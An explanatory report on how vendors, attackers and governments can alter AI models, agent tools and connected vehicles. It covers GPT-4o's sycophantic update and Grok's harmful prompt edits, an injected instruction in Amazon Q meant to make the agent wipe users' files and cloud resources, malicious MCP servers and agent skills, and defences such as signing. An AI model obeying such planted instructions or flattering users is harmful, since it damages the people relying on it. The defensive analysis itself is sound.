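A change to a system prompt affects only the people who use that particular service. xAI said that the July fault affected only the bot on X. A company that connects its own software to Grok through an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) normally writes its own system prompt, and would not have noticed the fault. But that company does not fully control the instructions Grok receives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI's published files include prefix prompts, which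 xAI injects for models it serves through the API.

### GPT-4o: an approved change to the weights

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Nobody at the company had broken any rules, but the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

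This time the weights had changed, because OpenAI had trained the model further with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

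OpenAI's review was more thorough than anything xAI described for its prompt edits, but it still failed. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were good. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance.

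By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit used the same power that caused the trouble at xAI. A vendor that needed every customer's consent to change a prompt would have left the flattering model untouched for longer. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep the ability to make live edits, though it is hard to guard against misuse by one person without losing speed.

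### Which controls a customer can check

Two-person review means that no change goes live until a second person has approved it. It would probably have stopped the May edit, provided the software enforced it. The July fault would have been harder to catch, because the reviewer would have seen a change to some code, while the dangerous text was in old instructions that the code picked up from elsewhere. To catch this kind of fault, the reviewer needs to see the complete text that the model will receive. Customers can't watch the review, so they have to trust the vendor or, at best, ask for an outside auditor's report.

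Published prompts look easier to check, but this depends on the vendor publishing them diligently. xAI did so on 15 July 2025, when it announced two more fixes to Grok's prompt and put the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). One fix addressed how Grok responded when asked for its surname. It had been searching the web, finding jokes about its earlier behaviour and sometimes answering "MechaHitler".

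xAI has not kept this up. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, likewise lists the last change as six months old and the project as inactive. xAI changed Grok's prompts repeatedly in 2025, so it more likely stopped publishing than stopped editing. The Institute still describes the company as releasing its prompts "regularly", which is hard to square with the date.

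Anthropic does better, publishing the prompts for Claude's website and apps and logging the changes. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called it the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. But the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't apply to the API. The Institute found no published system prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or the three Chinese companies it examined.

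A customer who reads a published prompt can't verify that the vendor is using it. Willison suggested that xAI automatically update the GitHub page whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would prevent honest lapses but not deception, because the vendor would control the updating program. Outsiders would need something closer to the signed and publicly logged releases that some software projects use. Regulators may be slightly better placed than customers, because companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as xAI has, agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

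Fixed versions are the most useful control for a business customer. The customer's software requests a version with a particular date, rather than "the current model", and the vendor promises not to change that version. This would have protected a customer from the GPT-4o update. The vendor can still retire the version later, and the promise covers only the weights unless the vendor also promises not to change its own hidden instructions.

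A customer can test that promise, but only by checking the model's answers. Suppose a bank puts the same 200 questions to its model every Monday and normally gets about 4 unacceptable answers. If it gets 20 one Monday, it can be confident that something changed, because chance would almost never produce such a jump. It can't tell whether the vendor altered the weights, the prompt or the joining program. The test also misses changes on subjects the questions don't cover, and a vendor that wanted to cheat could recognise the questions and answer them with the old version.

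In a staged release, the vendor gives a change to a few users first and watches what happens. If a service handles a million requests an hour, a bad prompt that is live for 16 hours affects 16 million requests, but only 160,000 if the vendor limits it to 1% of requests at first. That is still enough for the vendor to notice a bot that praises Hitler. A staged release is less likely to reveal a bot that flatters people. OpenAI's small trial group, for example, approved of the new, flattering version of GPT-4o. Customers generally can't tell whether they are in the first 1%.

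Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is the only control whose effect a customer can observe directly, by checking whether the old behaviour comes back. But customers can't roll back a hosted model themselves. The vendor decides whether there is a problem and when to act, and in July xAI took hours to act although the evidence was public.

### When the customer is in another country

A hospital in Spain that rents an American model is the operator of its assistant. The vendor can change nearly all of the system and is subject to American law. The vendor becomes a foreign operator if it redirects the assistant to serve its own purposes or its government's.

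A June 2026 order relied on this kind of access to cut foreign nationals off from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, saying this was the only way to ensure compliance. Its older models stayed available.

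The Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a technique for bypassing the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that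 similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

The American government may have had good reasons, and it did not make either model work against its users. Still, customers abroad lost a product for 18 days because of a decision they had no say in. A Spanish hospital could prepare for such a loss by contracting for a second model, preferably from a vendor in another country.

A quiet change is harder to prepare for. No order to change a hosted model's answers for foreign customers is publicly known, but the vendor has the access to make such a change and could limit it to one country or one account. Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because it was posting nonsense in front of millions of people. If a hospital's assistant began to favour one American drug company, it would do so in private and in plausible language. Only the hospital's staff would be in a position to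 notice, and they would need records of its earlier answers.

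## Tampered updates to AI tools, agent skills and models

xAI and OpenAI could change their chatbots without sending their customers anything. Many other AI products run at least partly on the customer's own machine, so each new version has to get there through an update channel. An outsider who slips a change into that channel can reach everyone who installs the next version, without attacking any of them individually.

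In July 2025 an outsider tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, by inserting instructions to erase users' files and cloud data. Amazon shipped the instructions in an official release. The extension had about 950,000 installations, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business.

### How the instructions got into Amazon's release

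The extension's source code is public on GitHub, and anyone can propose a change. Proposals are normally harmless because they take effect only if someone with write access accepts them. But Amazon built and tested the code with an automatic service called CodeBuild, which could run a stranger's proposal before anyone had approved it. The service also held an access token, which works like a password for the repository. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explained in a bulletin that the outsider had used this weakness to extract the token from the service's memory.

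The token could change the code as well as read it, so the outsider no longer needed anyone's approval to change it. CodeBuild had run the outsider's code with Amazon's permissions, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses GitHub's public records to trace the next steps. On the evening of 13 July, the outsider put the malicious instructions in a file, and twenty minutes later changed the packaging script so that the official build would include them. Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the instructions inside on 17 July.

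The inserted code was meant to start Q with every tool enabled and confirmation requests turned off. It would then prompt Q to delete the user's files and cloud resources, including servers, stored data and user accounts, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The outsider did not need to change the model's weights.

### A syntax error and a quiet withdrawal

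The code never ran because, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), it contained a syntax error. SC Media reported that the outsider claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Whether or not that is true, Amazon's controls did not keep the code from reaching users.

Amazon said that no customer resources had been affected. Last Week in AWS objected that Amazon couldn't know this, because the prompt instructed Q to record its deletions only on the user's machine. This was a fair objection to Amazon's first statement, but the syntax error mostly resolves it. Amazon could establish by reading the code that it couldn't run on any machine and so hadn't deleted anything.

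Amazon removed the malicious change on 18 July and released a clean version, 1.85.0, early the next day, about 31 hours after the compromised version, 1.84.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and revoked the stolen credentials. Amazon seems to have learned of the change from outsiders. AWS credited security researchers, while Last Week in AWS credited a reporter's questions.

Amazon was slower to tell its customers, publishing its first security notice on the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media reported the story that morning. It initially said that customers needed to take no further action, but AWS later advised them to remove every copy of version 1.84.0. That was better advice, because withdrawing a version from a marketplace does not delete it from machines that already have it.

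A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the attack, as would requiring a second person to approve changes to the released code. Human review sometimes catches malicious code. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a test had tried to add malicious code to a public project and that a maintainer had rejected it.

Four other Amazon repositories had a weakness similar to the one in the Amazon Q repository. They were meant to let only trusted contributors start automatic builds, but the filter that recognised those contributors was too loose, according to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026). A stranger could have gained administrative control. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the problem, and Amazon fixed it within 48 hours. Wiz's *CodeBreach* places it in the same pattern as the Amazon Q attack.

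### A package that turned malicious in its sixteenth version

Unlike the outsider in the Amazon case, the developer of postmark-mcp did not have to steal write access, because the package was the developer's own.

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. This one let agents send email through the email service Postmark. The developer published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, under a name that made it look official. Postmark denies any connection with the server in its *Security Alert*. According to the security company Koi, the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub.

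The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email an agent sent. The agent had no way to notice, because the tool's output showed that the message had been sent normally.

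Koi guessed that the package was exposing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, which nobody measured. The true figure could be much lower, because ThaiCERT counts only 1,643 downloads in total, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying, but installed copies kept forwarding email.

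Users had good reason to trust the first 15 versions, but could tell almost nothing from them about the next one. A careful review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

### Model names that changed hands

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, identifies each model by a name in the form Author/ModelName. Programs often use this name to download the model automatically. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that the name could come to refer to a different model without any change to the program requesting it.

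When an author deleted an account, Hugging Face made the name available again, so a stranger could register it and upload a new model under the old title. Some authors had transferred their model to another account before deleting their own, perhaps after a company merger, and Hugging Face redirected requests to the new location. Customers' programs kept working, so customers had no sign that the old name was available. Once a stranger registered it, the redirect stopped and requests went to the stranger's model.

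Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code, and deployed it through the service. The code gave them access to the machine or container running the model. They also found thousands of public software projects that relied on names anyone could claim.

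This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. An attacker could also do damage without breaking into the machine, and a replacement model that answered normally except on one subject would be much harder to notice.

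### Skills that take orders after installation

OpenClaw, an agent that users run on their own computers, can install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Many early skills were malicious, so ClawHub added two automatic scanners. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

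Three were fairly ordinary malware. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and the third got a similar program past both scanners. A fourth, letssendit, directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received theirs, and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

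The fifth, money-radar, comes closest to an agent working for a foreign operator. It presented itself as an adviser that compared banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, with links that earned the publisher a commission. Money-radar is a real version of the paper-buying assistant that someone had told to prefer Supplier B, except that the publisher could change what every user's agent recommended at any time by editing the list.

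Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two much larger campaigns in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. One, in February, compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. The other, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole passwords and access keys from programmers' machines. The researchers blame the design of skills as well as lax marketplaces. A user typically approves a skill once, after which its instructions carry much the same authority as the operator's.

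Scanning a skill's code before publication can also miss attacks that change the code later. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, built skills whose code was harmless when published but whose written instructions led the agent to alter it during use. The attack's average success rate ranged from about 19% to 44% across five models. Making the skill files read-only cut the rate to zero, and ordinary skills kept working because they don't need to rewrite themselves. Read-only files would not have stopped money-radar, however, because its publisher changed only the list on the server.

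### Hashes and signatures

The simplest defence against a swapped file is a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. An attacker trying random files would need about 2^256 attempts to match a given hash. AWS published the hash of Amazon Q 1.84.0, which lets a company search its machines for the bad version even if the file has been renamed.

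The hash used to check a model must come from somewhere the attacker can't change. If an attacker can replace both the model and the hash displayed next to it, the two will still match.

Signing solves this by tying the hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make new ones. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works roughly like this:

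1. The publisher calculates a hash h_i for every file f_i that belongs to the model. These can include the settings and training data as well as the weights.
2. The publisher writes all the hashes in one list, M = (h_1, h_2, …, h_n).
3. The publisher uses the private key to calculate a signature σ for M, and distributes M and σ alongside the model.
4. The recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with M, and uses the public key to check that σ belongs to M.

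If an attacker changes a single weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the one in the signed list. If the attacker changes the list to match, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the private key. The signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't swap a settings file undetected either.

The recipient must also decide whose signature to expect. Someone who registered an abandoned name on Hugging Face could validly sign the replacement model with their own key. A program that accepted any valid signature would install that model, but requiring the original author's signature would prevent this.

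### Fixed versions and public logs

Staying on a chosen version works for downloaded models and packages as well as for hosted models. On Hugging Face, users do this by specifying both the model's name and the identifier of a particular saved state of its files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this, and for important systems they suggest keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would never have received the malicious line of code.

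Locking a tool to one version also blocks repairs. A company that had locked Amazon Q to version 1.84.0 would have kept the bad version after Amazon replaced it. A short delay is often a good compromise. Amazon replaced 1.84.0 after 31 hours, so a company that waited a week before installing anything new would have skipped it. The delay works only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime, and it is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

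Public logs make it harder to issue a bad release in secret. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore, a free signing service, records signatures in Rekor, a log that anyone can read. A thief who steals a developer's credentials can put a valid signature on a poisoned model. But if users' software rejects any release missing from the log, the thief has to create a public entry, and the developer can see that someone else signed a model with their credentials.

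A log would also make it risky for a vendor to send one customer a special version, because the vendor would have to log that version's hash and outsiders could ask why they had never seen the matching file. But someone has to be watching the log, and some customers may have installed the file before anyone notices.

### Having a machine prove what it runs

A customer who uses a hosted model never receives its files, so the customer cannot hash them to check for tampering. Remote attestation partly solves this problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes it as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The customer checks this statement before trusting the machine.

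Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, combines attestation with a public log. Apple puts a hash of each release of its server software in the log and makes the software available for researchers to inspect. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software being loaded and signs the result. The iPhone then encrypts the user's request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. If an Apple employee secretly installed altered software on a server, users' phones would not send it anything.

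Apple could still log a harmful release and run it openly, and users would then depend on researchers to find the problem. Users must also trust the hardware, which Apple designs. Still, Apple would find it much harder to make a secret change than xAI did with Grok's prompt. A chatbot vendor could use the same method to prove which system prompt it was running, if the measurement included the prompt. If the server loaded the prompt after the measurement, as ordinary data, the attestation would stay valid whatever the prompt contained.

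### Compressed copies break the chain

Even when a developer has correctly signed a model, people may run a different version. Users with ordinary computers usually download a compressed copy made by someone who often has no connection with the developer. That person has rounded each weight to fewer bits to save memory. The rounding changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer applies to it.

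One way to check such a copy is to repeat the compression and see whether the hashes match. Programmers already check ordinary software by rebuilding it, and independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all the information an outsider would need to repeat the compression.

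This is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the 198, because different computers can round the same numbers slightly differently, and the publishers had not recorded the settings that determine how. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found one setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The gap looks fairly easy for publishers to close.

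### Who signs models now

OpenSSF released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has since built signing into its publishing process and signs every model in its NGC catalogue. Google tried a prototype on Kaggle, its site for data scientists, that signs models automatically during upload and logs each signature (OpenSSF, 2025, *Case Study*). Signing remains far from routine on model-sharing sites.

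Some of the obstacles to signing models are practical. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that models range from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte, and that each one needs a new hash and signature whenever someone retrains or compresses it. Habit is probably a bigger obstacle. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Hugging Face with three older software libraries, found that adoption followed the libraries' rules more closely than news of attacks. If that pattern holds, a signing requirement on Hugging Face could increase adoption more than another attack like the one on Amazon Q would.

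### When the signature is genuine

A valid signature does not show whether a file is safe, and in most of these cases the harmful version came from the expected source.

| Case | Weak point | Would checking signatures have stopped it? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | The build service held a token that could change the code | No, because Amazon itself issued the release | A weaker token; a second person's approval |
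| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Users trusted later versions because earlier ones had worked | Only if users had insisted on Postmark's own signature | A fixed version; a review of each update |
| Re-registered model names | Programs relied on the name alone | Yes, if they had required the original author's signature | A fixed version; a private copy |
| money-radar | The skill fetched new data from its publisher at each use | No, because the skill's files stayed the same | Limits on which servers the agent could contact |

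Amazon was an honest signer that someone had compromised, while the developer of postmark-mcp was the adversary. Liu and Tsai likewise point out that someone who inserts a hidden trigger while compressing a model can sign the result as validly as an honest publisher. The signature does help investigators afterwards, because it identifies the signing key. That may deter a freelance developer who publishes under a real name, but it is less likely to deter a manufacturer acting on its government's orders.

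Operators therefore need protection that still works when a genuine update is harmful. The most reliable kind limits what the tool can do, and it must be kept where the tool's publisher cannot change it. A programmer whose cloud account did not allow Q to delete stored data would have kept that data even if the wiper had worked. Similarly, a separate program between a firm's agent and the outside world, set to hold any email with an unfamiliar recipient, would have stopped the first blind copy from postmark-mcp.

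## Buses and cars that a foreign manufacturer can update

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested two electric buses to find out whether outsiders could interfere with them. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one of the buses, could reach that bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory stop it. Yutong has this access because it maintains the bus's software, so signing updates does not protect against a harmful update from Yutong itself.

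The bus had little or nothing that counts as AI. But self-driving vehicles depend on trained models, and manufacturers update those models through the same kind of connection. The United States has responded by banning certain vehicle software linked to China or Russia. The European Union, Japan and others use UN rules to certify how manufacturers of any nationality secure their updates.

### Two buses in a mine

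Ruter ran the test, called "Lion Cage", inside a mountain at Sandvika, near Oslo, according to Bus-News. The rock blocked outside signals. Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The authority wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could access the controls remotely, according to its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

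The VDL bus cannot receive software over the air, so a technician has to connect to it physically to update it. This rules out remote tampering through updates, but it also means a technician must visit every bus to fix a software flaw.

The Yutong bus connects to the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. The connection, which Yutong uses for updates and diagnostics, gives access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report stopping a bus this way. A manufacturer with the same access to a whole fleet could perhaps stop it during an evacuation.

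The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send images to anyone. ScandAsia reported that Ruter also found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access. The update channel did not look like a concealed shut-off switch either. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) points out that a manufacturer hiding such a switch would probably have buried it deeper in the bus's systems. Other modern buses with over-the-air updates raise the same concern, whoever makes them.

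Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them, but an attacker who had found them first might have been able to reach buses without Yutong's help.

### Yutong's reply

According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval. The company said the updates affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics, but not vehicle control, and that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt. EVMagz reports that Yutong also denied that anyone could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration through a software connection.

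That denial and Ruter's finding could both be true, because a bus without power stops even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. The claim that updates don't affect vehicle control is harder to reconcile with the finding. Perhaps Yutong was describing the updates it normally sends, while Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. Storing data in Frankfurt may protect passengers' privacy, but it doesn't affect who can stop the bus.

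Ruter has real control over updates if the bus itself rejects any that have not been approved. If Yutong's promise to ask for approval depends only on its staff following a procedure, they could skip it, as an xAI employee did when editing Grok's prompt.

### Putting the operator in the middle

The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so the bus is easy to isolate. To enforce its own control, Ruter is building firewalls around that route and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its engineers can examine updates before they reach the bus. Ruter will also set stricter security requirements for future purchases, and it is working with the Norwegian authorities on national requirements.

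This approach works even if Yutong is dishonest or under orders, because Ruter can cut the connection in a crisis. Examining updates is less reliable because manufacturers usually deliver software in a form that is hard for people to read, and a driving model's weights, like Claude's, would reveal little on inspection.

Ruter could also release each update in stages, starting with a few buses. That would limit the damage from an update that disabled the battery immediately, but an update written to disable it on a certain date six months later would pass the trial.

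The firewall will also become harder to build. Ruter says today's buses have about the same functions as a car from 2016, and that it wants protections in place before the next generation connects more systems. On a self-driving bus, the software that receives updates may also control the steering.

### The American rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its connected-vehicle rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The Bureau first considered covering six vehicle systems and settled on two. One is the connectivity system, meaning the modems, antennas and software through which a car communicates with the outside world. The other is the automated driving system, which drives the car at least some of the time.

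The Bureau gave two main reasons for including automated driving. An automated driving system has access to almost everything in the car, so an update could, for example, make it open a door while the car is moving. The system is also opaque, because a carmaker that buys it probably doesn't know everything the supplier trained it on and cannot find the line of code that determines how it responds to a given situation.

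The rule bans the import and sale of cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. It also bans connectivity hardware from these companies. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell cars containing these systems even if all the parts come from elsewhere. This makes sense because the carmaker would still control the cars' software updates.

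The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Hardware without a model year falls under the ban from 1 January 2029, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The automated driving category does not include driver assistance that leaves a person in charge. The Bureau also left out battery management systems, although Ruter's concern was remote access to the battery. The Bureau reasoned that an attacker would mostly get in through the connectivity system, so it should control that system.

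### What a government can make a company do

The rule treats a manufacturer's good intentions as insufficient because its government may overrule them. The Bureau says Beijing can use several Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, to compel companies to support security work. It adds that China often forbids companies to disclose that they have received such a request. An honest employee at Yutong might therefore be unable to refuse an order or warn Ruter about it.

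Chinese rules also require companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the authorities before fixing them. These reports could help the state break into a vehicle without asking the manufacturer for anything more.

These laws give the Chinese government leverage over manufacturers, but they are not evidence that it has ordered one to sabotage a vehicle. The Bureau concedes that many of the risks are "forward-looking". One commenter objected that Chinese companies have good reason not to exploit vehicles, since doing so could cause a conflict. The Bureau replied that the strategic benefit might outweigh the harm. That is plausible in a war, but the objection seems stronger in peacetime, because a manufacturer caught disabling a customer's buses would struggle to sell more abroad.

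Other countries besides China can also give such orders. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. A Norwegian authority that excluded manufacturers because their governments could compel them would have to consider American suppliers too, though it might reasonably trust one government more than another.

### Exemptions and licences

The software ban exempts cars from before model year 2027, and the rule also exempts repair parts for cars from before model year 2030. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the rule excludes firmware, the basic software built into hardware. A Chinese modem with Chinese firmware can therefore still go into a 2028 car.

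Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt too, whoever wrote it, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it afterwards. *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* (Jacobs) describes Chinese firms selling or spinning off operations before the deadline. Eagle Wireless, an Ohio company, bought code from Quectel, China's largest maker of cellular modules. After such a sale, the Chinese firm can no longer send updates, but anything it hid in the code beforehand would still be there.

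Companies can also apply for permission to sell a car that the rule would otherwise ban. Ford did so for the Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China. The department gave permission to Volvo, which the Chinese company Geely controls, in May 2026 and turned down Polestar, another Geely brand, in June. Volvo has built cars in South Carolina since 2018, which may have helped. The department does not publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether Volvo offered better safeguards or just had more American jobs at stake.

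### Trucks, buses, drones and robots

The bus that Ruter tested would fall outside the American rule, which excludes vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) when fully loaded. The Bureau promised a separate rule for trucks and buses. The Trump administration then paused a measure against Chinese electric trucks and buses before a planned summit with China's president (Alper, 2026, *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*). The Commerce Department also withdrew its proposed drone rule in January 2026 (PetaPixel, 2026, *US Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Restrictions on Chinese-Made Drones*). Chinese companies still cannot get new drone models approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates wireless equipment, but they can sell models it approved earlier.

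For robots, by contrast, the FCC banned imports of new foreign models on 28 July 2026, citing insecure over-the-air updates and the danger that someone could take control of the machines. The ban covers almost any wireless ground robot that weighs more than 2 kg and can sense its surroundings, including robot vacuums, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. In its case for the ban, the government mentioned Chinese robot dogs in which researchers had found what appeared to be preinstalled remote access to the cameras and controls. Such access is more worrying than Yutong's declared maintenance link, though a maintenance feature left in by mistake could look much the same.

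Congress may soon go further than the existing rule. On 2 December 2026, negotiators from both parties announced that they had agreed on the text of the Connected Vehicle Security Act, and the House scheduled a vote for 9 to 11 December. The bill needs a two-thirds majority in the House and must then pass the Senate. The dates below come from *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026) and the existing rule.

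| | Existing rule | Proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and automated driving software in cars | Model year 2027 | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware in cars | Model year 2030 | 1 January 2030 |
| Electronics that monitor an electric car's battery | Not covered | Model year 2032, or 2034 if the department delays it |
| Vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Not covered | Imports from 2027; manufacture, sales, software and hardware from 31 December 2032 |

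The Act would also apply to North Korea and Iran, and would prevent Chinese carmakers from getting around the ban by opening American factories. In January, President Trump had said Chinese carmakers were welcome to build plants in the United States. The Act is more consistent on security grounds than his position, because a car assembled in Michigan can still receive its updates from Shenzhen.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

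UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity in cars, buses and trucks, and UN Regulation 156 covers their software updates. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new vehicles to comply with them. Norway follows the EU's vehicle rules, so the new Yutong bus presumably needed approval under both.

Under Regulation 155, a national authority or its appointed inspectors first examine how the manufacturer manages security across the company. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them. The regulation lists threats to consider, including forged updates, stolen cryptographic keys and employees who abuse their access. After selling the vehicle, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

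Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to record each update and the vehicles it is meant for. The manufacturer must protect updates against forgery and alteration, which in practice means signing them. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what an update is for before it runs. An update that could affect something the authorities approved, such as the brakes, may need a new approval before release.

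Together these rules give investigators a record of what the manufacturer says it installed and when, but the manufacturer can still install updates.

### A compelled manufacturer and a stolen key

Certification would give little protection if a government ordered a carmaker to disable its vehicles in another country, because the carmaker would use its own key and could follow its usual procedure until release. An authority that checks some updates in advance might notice a harmful one, but a company acting under orders could describe it as a routine repair. An importing country that had already excluded the manufacturer would have none of these vehicles on its roads.

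The exclusion rule would not help if criminals, perhaps hired by a foreign state, stole the update key of an American carmaker with no Chinese suppliers. It regulates who supplies the software, not how well the carmaker protects its update channel. Such a theft could do more damage than a malicious update from a Chinese brand, because Chinese brands sell very few cars in the United States and a large American company may be able to update millions. The UN regulations at least require manufacturers to guard their keys and look for intrusions.

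Certification also helps when an honest manufacturer releases a bad update, which is the most common kind of failure. A requirement to restore the earlier version could protect a driver whose car lost power halfway through an installation, though it would not stop a saboteur.

The American bans apply to imports and sales, so they come too late for vehicles already on the road, which keep the update channels they came with. A proposed section of the 2027 defence bill would keep certain foreign-linked vehicles off military sites, according to Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*. That would limit what a compromised car could observe or block, and would cost much less than replacing the car.

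### Costs and missing evidence

Exclusion is expensive because teams in several countries often write a car's software together. An association of parts suppliers asked the Bureau whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code". Carmakers have to trace code through several layers of suppliers, some of which refuse to show it. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their own supply chains by 2027. The main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, nevertheless supported the rule and thought its deadlines struck a good balance.

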